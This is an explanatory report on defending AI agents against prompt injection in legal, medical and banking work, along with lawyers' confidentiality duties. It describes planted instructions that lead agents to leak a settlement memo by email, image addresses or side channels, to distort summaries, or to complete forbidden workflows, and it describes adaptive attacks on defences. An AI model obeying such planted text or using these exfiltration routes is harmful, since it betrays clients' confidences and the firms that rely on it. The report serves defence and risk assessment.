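The figures for CaMeL with o3 come from its developers, as Narisetty and colleagues report them. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the fragments of text by which vendors charge. It blocked every attack with a loss of seven percentage points, which seems acceptable, but Hu and colleagues found that CaMeL halved the number of completed tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. To save computing time, they allowed the planner three tries at each program instead of ten, but that explains only a small part of the difference, since CaMeL's developers had reported about 35% for this model. The planner has to write a correct program without seeing any of the data, which probably requires a strong model, so the loss may be smaller with the best models of late 2026.

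The FIDES percentages are simple averages over the four kinds of account. Costa and colleagues also ran FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and 21 attacks succeeded. Hiding untrusted text from the planner therefore stopped most of the attacks, and the checks stopped the rest. Many of the lost tasks were ones FIDES is supposed to refuse. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how planted instructions work.

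Kolluri and colleagues recovered some of the lost work by telling the planner about the labels and rules so it could plan around them. They also let it ask the user to vouch for a document. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can confirm the email once instead of approving ten actions. With OpenAI's o3-mini, their agent, Prudentia, completed 59.1% of tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asked before every significant action. But these tests assume that the person always approves the right actions and stops the wrong ones, which real users don't always do.

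Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a second benchmark, ASB, where it cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. But almost all of these results come from attacks that researchers did not tailor to the defence. Guards also looked strong in such tests until attackers adapted to them.

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues published a small adaptive test of Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a weak model that anyone can download, both as the agent and to write the rules. Their attack presented the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, so that the rule-writing model might permit it. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. The researchers suspect that the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the attack's weakness may explain the low rate as much as Progent does.

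The averages also include the simulated office account, where no attack succeeded even without a defence. Excluding it, the average attack success rate is 38.7% without Progent, 6.4% with it, and 4.0% under the adaptive attack. On these figures, Progent still removes most of the risk, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model.

Hu and colleagues tried a stronger attack on Twin Agent while it used GPT-5.2 to repair software. They took over the Explore Agent completely and made it pass on hints they had refined against the Safe Agent. The Safe Agent carried out the malicious action in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. They reran those 11 cases five times each and the attack never succeeded again, so its success seems to depend largely on chance. An opponent who can plant instructions in many documents can make many attempts.

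Hu and colleagues also tested Twin Agent on 60 customer-service and finance tasks from DTap's simulated workplaces. With GPT-5.2, the attack success rate fell from 10.0% to 3.3%, and the agent completed 95% of tasks with or without the defence. They did not test it on the legal tasks, where GPT-5.2 had done far worse, so Twin Agent's value to a law firm is still unknown.

These designs should hold up better than guards, because an attacker's wording cannot change what a fixed rule allows. The attacker can still look for a harmful result that the rules allow, which Narisetty and colleagues name as the next attack to test. The letter that carries the settlement ceiling to an approved address is an example.

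### Wrong labels, misleading summaries and side channels

Every design that tracks sources depends on somebody labelling them correctly. If the client forwards a file with a note that it came from the other side, a system that labels email by its sender will still treat the file as the client's own. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe the same problem within an organisation, where a trusted employee copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system records only the employee as its author. Their system allows an action only if everyone whose text influenced it could have taken that action themselves. An opponent has no right to send email from the firm's account, so document 4,117 could never cause the agent to send one. But their proof assumes that the system knows who wrote every input, which is not true of the forwarded file.

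Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed specified well enough how to assign these first labels. They add that the version of FIDES available to developers treats unlabeled data as trusted. A firm could avoid much of the problem by treating every attachment as untrusted, whoever sent it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, similarly suggest tagging uploaded files so that their contents cannot trigger actions such as external email without explicit permission.

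If the opponent's file gets the wrong trust label, the agent may follow instructions in it, but the strict rule still blocks the email because the opponent is not on the memo's list of permitted readers. A mistake in the list itself is more dangerous. If someone saves the memo in a folder that the firm shares with the opponent, the system may add the opponent to the list, and the code will then allow the email.

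Separation also does little to prevent summaries that mislead without leaking secrets. In Costa and colleagues' example, an email contains an instruction that makes the isolated model produce an empty summary. No secret leaks and no rule blocks the summary, but the user learns nothing about the email. Similarly, clause 14 could make the agent leave a failed safety inspection out of its summary of the maintenance contract, which might lead the defence firm to settle on worse terms.

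A lawyer writing a letter might also quote another client's settlement from a summary, believing the settlement to be public. The label would stop this if the lawyer wrote the letter in the same system, but it would be lost if the lawyer copied the sentence into an ordinary email program.

An outsider can sometimes learn a secret from what an agent does, without seeing any text that contains it. Security researchers call this a side channel. In Tallam and Miller's example, a program contacts a website as many times as a secret number indicates, so anyone who can read the website's log can learn the number by counting the requests. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, one of which used an error that occurred only when the secret met a certain condition.

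Costa and colleagues chose not to block leaks of this kind in FIDES. Once the agent had read anything secret, the system would have to forbid almost every action that an outsider can observe, which they consider too restrictive. They are probably right for a general office assistant. But an agent that reviews documents for the defence firm has little need to contact outside websites while it has the settlement memo open, so the firm would lose little by accepting that restriction.

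## What safeguards can a law firm, clinic or bank put in place now?

The most effective safeguard is to split the work so that the agent reading an opponent's documents either cannot see the client's file or cannot send anything outside the firm. Products on sale in 2026 have settings that come close to each of these arrangements. Many offices instead give the agent full access and ask a person to approve each risky step. This protects less than it seems to, because people approve most requests they are shown, including ones they should refuse.

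### Three ways to set up the document review

The defence firm could give its agent only the opponent's documents, or add the client's file, or add both the file and email.

| Set-up | Condition removed | What a planted instruction could still do | Work the firm loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser: opponent's documents, no tools | Access to the client's file, and the outbound channel | Distort a summary or leave something out | Comparing the documents with the client's account |
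| Reader: both sets of documents, no outbound channel | The outbound channel | Distort the comparison, or put the ceiling into a draft that a lawyer later sends | Sending messages, filing papers, live web research |
| Full agent: both sets of documents and email | None | Email the memo to the opponent | None, apart from time spent on approvals |

Even the summariser holds confidential information, because its context includes the lawyer's requests. An opponent who saw a request to find everything about the March inspection would learn what worries the firm. The request could leak through an image address, so the firm should turn off image loading for the summariser too.

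When the firm uses the reader, the opponent can learn the settlement ceiling only if a person passes it on. The firm should therefore use the reader for internal comparisons and write letters to the opponent in a separate session without the memo. Lawyers also have to be careful when moving text between set-ups, because a summary of document 4,117 may repeat its planted clause, and pasting that summary into the full agent would bring back all three conditions.

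A clinic could use one session to summarise the letters a patient brings in and another, with no outbound channel, to draft notes for the patient's record. A bank could let an agent read a loan applicant's statements alongside that applicant's file and save its assessment in an internal folder. If the agent can open only that one file, an applicant who plants an instruction can learn little beyond the bank's opinion of the application. But strangers write some of the payment references on a bank statement and could plant instructions there, so the bank still needs to close the outbound channel.

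### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simple version of this choice. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

These are nearly Willison's three conditions, but C also covers changes such as deleting a record. If a task needs all three, Meta says a person should approve the agent's actions, or another reliable check should be in place. The law firm Mishcon de Reya explains the rule to its clients in *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments*.

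The reader can read untrusted text (A) and open the client's file (B), and the full agent can also send email (C). An agent with only B and C could read only text from trustworthy writers. That is difficult in litigation, because the client's file contains the opponent's letters. The firm would have to restrict the agent to a folder of documents that the firm or the client wrote.

Meta lets an agent switch from one pair of properties to another during a session if the switch blocks the path of an attack. For example, the agent could research case law online, lose its internet connection, and then open the client's file. The connection must stay off afterwards, and the agent's memory must not carry the text into a later session that has email.

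Meta acknowledges that a design can follow the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it. David C recommends a stricter principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads a party's text, its access rights should drop to that party's. The opponent may not open the settlement memo, so an agent that has read document 4,117 may not open it either. Of the three set-ups, only the summariser follows this principle. I would use the summariser by default for an opponent's documents and keep the reader for comparisons a lawyer could not reasonably do by hand.

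### Settings in current products

An agent usually has the same access rights as its user, so limiting it to one matter requires deliberate setup. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving an agent short-lived credentials that cover only its current task. Requiring approval before the agent sends anything is no substitute, because the agent may already have read a sensitive record, whose contents might leak by another route.

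For Microsoft 365, PromptArmor advises firms to reduce what each user can open. Administrators can also block downloads of files with a particular sensitivity label, which stops the agent from creating the kind of download links stolen in PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork. Staff can then view those files only in a browser and cannot print them or open them in Word. A firm could accept that for a settlement memo, but probably not for a contract that several people are editing.

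OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode as an optional setting for organisations, including users of ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI extended it to personal and small-business accounts in June. Lockdown Mode restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. It also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, and limits images in answers. These restrictions are fixed and do not depend on a model spotting an attack.

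The setting leaves several gaps, which OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the feature, describes:

- In workspaces that an organisation manages, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off every connected app. An administrator has to choose which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI advises against any action whose result an outsider might see.
- On personal and small-business accounts, the user can turn the setting off for a single chat.
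- It does not change memory, so a firm has to deal with that separately.
- It does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The published list of restrictions covers images but does not mention links that a lawyer might click, so a firm should test such links itself. OpenAI warns that a planted instruction can still make an answer wrong, and that some risk of confidential data leaking remains.

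A July 2026 article from the Cloud Security Alliance warns that web search and page fetching in Claude Cowork bypass the limits an administrator sets on network traffic. It recommends turning web search off unless staff need it and making connections to other systems read-only. Its author works for a company that sells agent security, but the advice is free to follow. LLRX points out that Anthropic strongly advises against using its own browser extension for sensitive information.

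If an agent needs to reach outside addresses, the firm should allow only a short list and exclude any address where a stranger can collect data, such as the Anthropic servers and Google forms used in the earlier leaks.

### How well people review approval requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with an agent that regularly asked for permission. Partway through, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

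The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. Still, real users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they may pay more attention to a whole task than to its separate steps, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

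*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem much closer to the defence firm's. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. A request to send the opponent a letter containing the settlement ceiling would look just as harmless.

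They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
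| The same facts, arranged to show where the data came from | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing people more information helped, but even with the best screen they approved about one in four unsafe requests. The gain from rearranging the facts on the screen could be due to chance. Real offices would probably do worse. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, while a lawyer who has approved 200 harmless requests has little reason to check the next one closely.

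Letting users set rules in advance did not solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds, using a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. One group of 35 chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as sending information or opening private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The agent attempted 245 actions outside its task in this group, and 148 went ahead, 133 of them with the person's approval. People who simply approved or refused each action blocked more.

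The firm should therefore centrally set the permission for outside messages to "never" for any agent that can open a client's file, rather than leave the choice to each lawyer. Where it does allow such messages, a lawyer should see the full text, the recipient, any attachments and the files the agent drew on. The lawyer should also get few other approval requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people for review, and Google DeepMind's warning about attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

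Reviewers may not notice when they miss an agent's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked an agent's programming work and were often highly confident while missing hidden defects. A long record of the agent's steps does not solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that people reading such a record missed small but important errors.

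### Letting software do the approving

Anthropic offers an automated check, called auto mode, that reviews each action instead of a person. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code in August 2026 and announced in October that it would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A small firm that believes its lawyers approve every action should check that they still do. Administrators on the Enterprise plan get an email before their default changes.

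Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode's check, the attempts succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's comparable check followed the planted instructions 5.83% of the time.

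These figures are far better than the ones from DTap's simulated law firm, but they come from coding tools, and the attacks had been refined against an older Claude model. Although no attack succeeded in the 72 scenarios tested, attacks could still work in up to about 4% of similar ones. In a separate test, Apollo Research wrote attacks specifically to get past the check, and 7% still got through after Anthropic had strengthened it.

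Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but wants independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. That approach suits the defence firm, because a check built largely around code, passwords and destructive commands may not flag a dollar figure in a letter as a secret.

### Logs that connect a document to an action

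If the agent tries to send the memo, the firm needs to know which document caused it. OpenAI recommends recording at least who started the task, which agent ran it, each action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries wrote together, also recommends recording the information the agent retrieved.

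Suppose the log shows that the agent read documents 4,112 to 4,117, opened the settlement memo, and then tried to email an unknown address. A lawyer can read those six documents to find the planted clause, instead of searching all 10,000. Blocked attempts should also trigger an alert, because attackers usually have to refine their instructions, and David C notes that failed actions can reveal an attack early.

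He suggests that a firm may need to keep the model's full input and output, while OpenAI advises removing or minimising sensitive content. A full log of this review would contain a second copy of the settlement memo. Document numbers, times and destinations are enough for most purposes. If the firm keeps more, it should limit access to the log to people on the matter's access list.

Not every product supplies such a record. In July 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance article reported that Cowork's activity was missing from Anthropic's audit logs and data exports on every plan. A firm could export some activity to its own monitoring system, but by default the export left out prompts and the names of the tools the agent used.

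### Why promises about training and storage do not stop the attack

Vendors often promise professionals not to train models on client data, or to delete it as soon as the model has answered. These promises limit what the vendor does with the data, but they do not stop the firm's own agent from sending it to someone else. In the settlement example, the agent emails the memo to the opponent even though the vendor keeps every promise. OpenAI treats the two risks separately. Turning on Lockdown Mode does not change whether the company may train on a user's conversations.

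Running the model on the firm's own computers keeps documents away from an outside vendor, but the model still reads the opponent's text, and the agent may still have access to email. OpenAI notes that the software connecting a model to its tools does not isolate anything by itself, wherever it runs. Cutting the local computer's outside connections would prevent direct exfiltration, but closing a hosted agent's outbound channels offers similar protection. Local models may also be easier to fool, since models with downloadable weights did far worse than Gemini 4 Argon in Google DeepMind's tests.

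### Questions to put to a vendor

Bush and Gray suggest asking how a tool separates instructions from supplied content, how the vendor tests it for planted instructions, and how the vendor reports vulnerabilities. A vendor can answer such questions with general assurances, so a firm should add questions whose answers it can check in the product:

- Can an administrator limit the agent to one matter, even if the lawyer using it can open thirty?
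- What can leave without a person's approval? The answer should cover web searches, images, link previews, messages to the user, and any service that fetches pages on the agent's behalf.
- Who can store or collect data at each address on the approved list?
- Does the page that displays answers load outside images or run code, including while the answer is still arriving?
- Does the approval screen show the whole message and the files behind it, and can the vendor change the approval default without the firm's consent?
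- What does the agent remember between sessions, and can the firm inspect, delete and disable that memory?
- Who tested the product against planted instructions, on which model, with how many attempts, and did the attackers know the defences?
- Do the logs list the documents the agent had read before each action?
- If something goes wrong, can the firm both stop the agent and cancel its credentials? OpenAI warns that stopping a task may leave a working credential with another service.

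David C advises buyers to beware of vendors who claim their products can "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer those who can explain how they reduce the risk.

### What official guidance says cannot be eliminated

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can fully remove. He recommends using ordinary code to limit what a system can do, and gives this priority over trying to keep hostile text out. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests the task may not suit a language model.

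The six agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. They also want a person to approve outbound network traffic where a mistake would do serious harm, under rules set by the operator rather than the agent. Taken literally, this advice rules out both the reader and the full agent for the settlement memo. The summariser has no tools and takes no actions, so it hardly counts as an agent under the agencies' definition.

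Their advice is sound for the full agent, where one missed instruction can disclose the memo, though it is stricter than many firms will accept. The reader is easier to defend if the firm has closed its outbound channels and can see what it does. In May 2026 the UK centre said that an agent is not ready for deployment if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

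In August the centre published interim recommendations on isolation, human oversight and tightly controlled access, which formal guidance will replace (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* covers them). The accountants' body ICAEW passed these on to its members in *Cyber roundup*, alongside a report on an incident involving AI agents. ICAEW added that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable, but the approval experiments suggest otherwise.

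## What do lawyers' ethics rules require?

American lawyers must make reasonable efforts to prevent client confidences from leaking. If a planted instruction gets the settlement memo out of the defence firm, whether the firm violated this duty depends mainly on whether its safeguards were reasonable. In 2026 several state bars explained how the duty applies to AI agents. California's bar told lawyers not to let an agent send client information outside without both safeguards and human review. After a leak, the firm must tell its client and may have to fight to keep the memo out of evidence. A lawyer who planted the instruction would have broken several ethics rules.

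### The duty and the standard of effort

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers only in states that adopt them, often with changes. Model Rule 1.6(a) forbids a lawyer to reveal information relating to a client's representation without the client's informed consent, unless representing the client implicitly calls for the disclosure or a listed exception applies, such as preventing a death. Rule 1.6(c) requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to that information and its inadvertent or unauthorised disclosure.

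Official comment 18 on the rule explains how to judge those efforts. The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025), an ethics opinion, reproduces its factors:

- how sensitive the information is
- how likely disclosure is without additional safeguards
- what those safeguards would cost
- how difficult they would be to put in place
- how far they would interfere with the lawyer's work for clients.

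The list is not exhaustive. A client can also demand stronger protection than the rule does, or give informed consent to weaker protection.

For the defence firm, most of these factors favour taking email away from the agent. Few facts in a lawsuit are more sensitive than a settlement ceiling. Nobody knows how often opponents plant instructions, but the tests on current agents show that some would obey them. Removing email costs little, and the lawyers can still have the agent compare the opponent's documents with the client's file. A firm that left email on for convenience would find that hard to defend. Under the last factor, though, the firm need not give up AI review altogether. It would have a good defence if it had closed every outbound channel it could reasonably find and data then left through an unknown flaw in the vendor's software.

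Comment 18 excuses a careful lawyer only under paragraph (c), so the lawyer may still violate paragraph (a). The Washington State Bar Association notes that a lawyer can violate Rule 1.6 by intentionally doing something that reveals information, even without meaning to reveal it. Its example is leaving a smart speaker listening in a law office. A disciplinary authority could argue that switching on an agent with email access is similar. That argument seems weaker when an outsider has tricked the agent, because the term "unauthorized disclosure" in paragraph (c) fits that event better.

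Rule 1.1, which requires competence, also affects what counts as reasonable. Its comment 8 says lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. By December 2019, 38 states had adopted this technology provision, some with variations, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Safeguarding Client Data*. The Washington opinion quotes a legal technology writer who says competence "does not mean perfection, expertise, or paranoia", but does require a basic understanding of the tool. A lawyer who gives an agent both the client's file and the opponent's documents should therefore at least know that the documents may contain instructions.

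Rule 5.3 covers nonlawyers who help lawyers, including outside companies. A firm's managers must make reasonable efforts to put measures in place so that these helpers act compatibly with the lawyers' duties, and a lawyer who directly supervises a helper must do the same for that helper. A lawyer who orders or ratifies a helper's breach is responsible for it. A manager or direct supervisor is also responsible if they learn of a breach in time to limit the harm and do nothing. Lawyers disagree about how this rule applies to an AI agent, which is not a person.

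### From email to generative AI

The ABA's ethics committee has applied these rules to new technology in formal opinions, which are advisory, though state bars often rely on them. In Opinion 477R (2017), on sending client information over the internet, the committee asked lawyers to understand the threat, find out where client information is stored and how it travels, match the protection to the information's sensitivity, train staff, and check vendors. It did not prescribe a fixed set of security measures. If strong protection is expensive or hard to get, the lawyer may need to discuss the cost with the client and obtain informed consent.

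This process suits agents fairly well. A firm that asks how client information is sent should discover that an agent can send it in an image address or a web request as well as by email. When the firm asks about the threat, it should consider who wrote the documents the agent will read.

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 483* (2018) addresses the aftermath of a cyberattack. In a passage reprinted by Hoeflich (2024), it says that law enforcement officials divide businesses into those that have been hacked and those that will be. The opinion concludes that lawyers must also make reasonable efforts to detect breaches. A lawyer who misses one has not necessarily broken the rules, because intruders can hide even from careful people. A lawyer who lacks the skill to choose safeguards can get help from an expert.

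A data leak is harder to detect when an agent causes it, because the log shows only an authorised request. Under Opinion 483's approach, a firm should at least record which documents the agent read before each outside action, if its product allows that.

Opinion 512, from July 2024, was the committee's first on generative AI. It concentrates on "self-learning" tools, which may use what a lawyer types to improve later answers. *ABA Formal Opinion 512*, a commentary by the software vendor Zuva, calls this part of the opinion the most problematic and influential. The committee warned that such a tool could improperly disclose one client's information even if only lawyers at the same firm used it. It therefore required lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering that client's information into a self-learning tool, and it did not accept a general clause in an engagement letter as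 consent.

A tool that never trains on client data avoids this risk, but an agent running on it can still carry information from one matter to another.

### What California now tells lawyers about agents

In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the state bar to consider adding its AI guidance to the official comments on the ethics rules and issuing new guidance on AI agents. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) resulted from that directive and replaced a 2023 version. The bar's trustees approved it in May 2026.

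The guidance sets higher standards for agents with more access and independence. Lawyers must limit which firm systems an agent can reach, monitor it, and reassess it as vendors change the model. They may not rely on a vendor's general marketing assurances. The guidance warns that a badly configured agent may disclose confidential information, including from one matter to another. Its strictest passage bars lawyers from deploying an agent in a way that permits "autonomous external transmission of client information", including automated messages, court filings and data transfers, without appropriate safeguards and human review.

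The guidance rules out an agent that can email the defence firm's opponent without a lawyer's approval. It also applies to other ways client information can leave the firm. In the Copilot case, the assistant put a user's data into an image address, and the browser sent the data out when it fetched the image. Had that data been client information, it would have left without anyone reviewing it. A firm that requires approval for every email could therefore still fail to meet the guidance if its agent's answers can load outside images. The firm could argue that it did not "permit" a route it had never heard of, but it is unclear from the guidance whether that argument would succeed.

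The words "safeguards and human review" also mean that an approval button is not enough by itself. This is sensible because people approved many dangerous requests in experiments. The guidance does not define an appropriate safeguard, but an obvious candidate would be a technical block that stops any session containing the settlement memo from sending outside messages.

A California statute requires lawyers to preserve client secrets "at every peril" to themselves, although the guidance describes their duty when using AI as making reasonable efforts. The guidance explains existing duties and is not itself a rule, so a lawyer who ignores it would face discipline for violating the underlying rule or statute.

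### Where California's proposed rule comments stand

The bar has also proposed changes to the official comments on six rules. According to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the first round of public comment closed on 4 May 2026, and the bar's ethics committee approved revised proposals on 12 June. The second round closed on 6 August. The proposals will take effect only if the California Supreme Court approves them.

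The proposal that matters most for agents would define what it means to "reveal" a client's information. Under this definition, a lawyer would reveal information by exposing it to a technological system if doing so created a substantial risk that someone would use it in a way inconsistent with the duty of confidentiality. The committee changed "material" risk in the first draft to "substantial" risk after public comment. Lawyers would have to consider whether the system keeps data or trains on it, how secure the system is, and whether outsiders could get access.

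Under this definition, the defence firm could violate the rule before anything leaked. Giving the memo to an agent that reads the opponent's documents and can send email might itself count as revealing it, if the risk of a leak is substantial, but giving it to an agent with no outbound channel probably would not. The committee seems to have been thinking mainly of storage and training, but its reference to access by third parties is broad enough to cover an opponent who plants instructions.

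California may also restrict lawyers' use of generative AI by statute. Its legislature voted for a bill to do so, according to World IP Review's *California votes for law to restrict use of genAI by lawyers* (2026). California is among the first states to take this step, according to the law firm Holland & Knight, cited in Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (2026).

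### Other American guidance in 2026

The Oregon State Bar addressed agents in *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), a February opinion on the chatbots that law firms put on their websites to recruit and question prospective clients. The bar gives the example of an agent that sends someone an engagement letter without consulting the lawyer, so that the person reasonably believes the firm has taken the case. The bar considers it prudent to have a lawyer approve an agent's independent actions. It also suggests keeping each client's information separate and checking both the vendor and the companies whose software the vendor builds on.

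An intake chatbot reads text from anyone who visits the website, and lawyers owe confidentiality to prospective clients even if they never take the case. An opponent could pose as a prospective client and type in an instruction to the chatbot. The separation Oregon recommends would limit the damage, particularly if the chatbot could read only the current visitor's answers and not existing clients' files.

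*New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (NWSidebar, 2026) interprets the opinion as applying Rule 5.3 to the company that supplies the agent, rather than treating the agent as an assistant. Most of the opinion supports this reading, since it discusses references, contracts and the vendor's security policies. But the opinion also relies on Rule 5.3 when it recommends approval of the agent's actions. California's ethics committee takes a clearer approach, deriving the duty to supervise "technological agents" from the duty of competence.

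The choice affects what a lawyer has to examine. A lawyer who supervises only the vendor might review just its contract and security certificates. But an agent can leak a memo even if the vendor keeps every promise. A lawyer who supervises the agent has to know what it can open, what it can send, and what it did. In either case, the duty of reasonable efforts under Rule 1.6(c) requires attention to the agent.

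Colorado took a lighter approach. On 8 January 2026 it became the first American jurisdiction to put AI-specific amendments into its ethics rules, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). Under a new passage, lawyers who use technology "directly or indirectly" may be accountable for a resulting violation. Other changes list the rules that AI can affect and remind lawyers to learn the risks. The article, co-written by a justice of the state's Supreme Court, calls the amendments "modest and neutral". They contain no specific safeguard for agents.

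In a report included in committee papers from the Colorado Supreme Court (2026), the Colorado Bar Association's AI task force recommends extra scrutiny of agents that can open client files, send messages or act on outside systems. The task force is most concerned about broad permissions combined with limited supervision and weak guardrails. It suggests narrow access, human approval, logs and masking of sensitive data. It also warns that a compromised agent could act with the firm's "apparent authority", because its messages would come from the firm's real accounts. These are recommendations to the bar association, not rules.

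The same papers contain guidelines that Rhode Island's Supreme Court adopted in June 2026. They are advisory, but two passages are stricter than most. A lawyer must tell a client when entering that client's information into generative AI. And when a firm screens a lawyer from a matter because of a conflict of interest, the screen must also cover the firm's AI tools. An agent that searches the whole document system could defeat a screen that works for people.

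The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) mentions agents but finds no need for new duties. It maintains that AI puts old obligations, such as confidentiality and supervision, into a new setting. It applies them to both sole practitioners and large firms, while recognising that their resources differ. The New York State Bar Association followed with *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October.

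California's guidance, Oregon's opinion, Colorado's amendments, Rhode Island's guidelines and ABA Opinion 512 do not mention prompt injection by name. The Colorado task force comes closest by referring lawyers to OWASP's list of the ten main risks in language model applications, where prompt injection is first. LLRX did name the threat in a June 2026 article for lawyers, and warned that current safeguards cannot reliably eliminate it for an agent that meets all three conditions for a leak.

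Lawyers still have this duty even if the rules don't name the threat. Opinion 477R already asks them to understand threats, and comment 8 asks them to keep learning. As courts punish people for planting instructions and professional journals report these cases, lawyers will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen the risk.

### England and Wales, and the rest of Europe

Paragraph 6.3 of the SRA's code of conduct requires solicitors in England and Wales to keep the affairs of current and former clients confidential unless the law requires or permits disclosure or the client consents. Unlike Model Rule 1.6(c), it has no "reasonable efforts" clause. In 1998 the House of Lords decided a dispute between Prince Jefri Bolkiah and the accountants KPMG, who had helped with his litigation and later took on work against his interests. Lord Millett described the duty as one to keep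 information confidential, "not merely to take all reasonable steps to do so".

KPMG had put an information barrier between the two teams, but the court found it inadequate. A firm in that position must show no real risk of the former client's information reaching the people acting against him. An English firm would struggle to show this if both teams used an agent that could search both files. The case concerned information moving within a firm, so it does not settle whether a solicitor who took every sensible precaution is liable when an outsider manipulates the firm's software.

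Under the SRA's code, solicitors are also accountable for work they do through others. If something goes wrong, they must be open with the client and, if the client is harmed, promptly explain what happened and its likely effect. The English rules therefore lead to much the same safeguards as the American ones, but a careful firm can take less reassurance from them after a leak.

The code of conduct of the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) applies to lawyers' cross-border work where national bars have adopted it. It requires lawyers to keep everything they learn in their professional activity confidential, with no time limit, and to require the same of their staff and anyone they engage to help provide their services. The CCBE's 2025 guide to generative AI applies these principles and advises against entering client data into AI tools without adequate safeguards. National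 law sets more detailed rules, and in some countries a lawyer who betrays a professional secret commits a crime.

### Telling the client

Rule 1.4 requires American lawyers to keep clients informed, which according to the State Bar of Michigan includes telling them when their confidential information has been compromised. Under Opinion 483, a lawyer must tell a current client about a breach that involved, or very likely involved, material confidential information, in enough detail for the client to decide what to do next.

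The defence firm should tell its client before the next round of negotiation, because once the opponent knows the ceiling, the client may want to withdraw an offer, change the ceiling, seek a court order or hire another firm. If the log shows that the agent opened the memo and contacted an unknown server, but not what it sent, the firm should say so instead of waiting until it is sure.

The committee found nothing in the ethics rules that creates a similar duty to notify former clients, although a contract or a data breach law may require notice. When information leaks between two current matters, the firm has to tell the bidder that its price reached the litigation team, but it cannot repeat the price when it explains the problem to the company in the lawsuit.

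Sometimes the firm also has to admit a mistake. In 2026 ABA committees proposed a new comment on Rule 1.4, drawn from a 2018 opinion, under which a lawyer should promptly tell a current client about a material error. Fear of embarrassment or a lawsuit does not justify withholding it. Under the text in the Colorado Supreme Court's committee papers, an error is probably material if a disinterested lawyer would expect it to cause financial loss or materially weaken the client's legal position. Leaving email enabled for an agent that then leaked the ceiling would very likely be a material error. Under the proposal, an error can also create a conflict between lawyer and client, which may require the lawyer to withdraw or get the client's written consent to continue.

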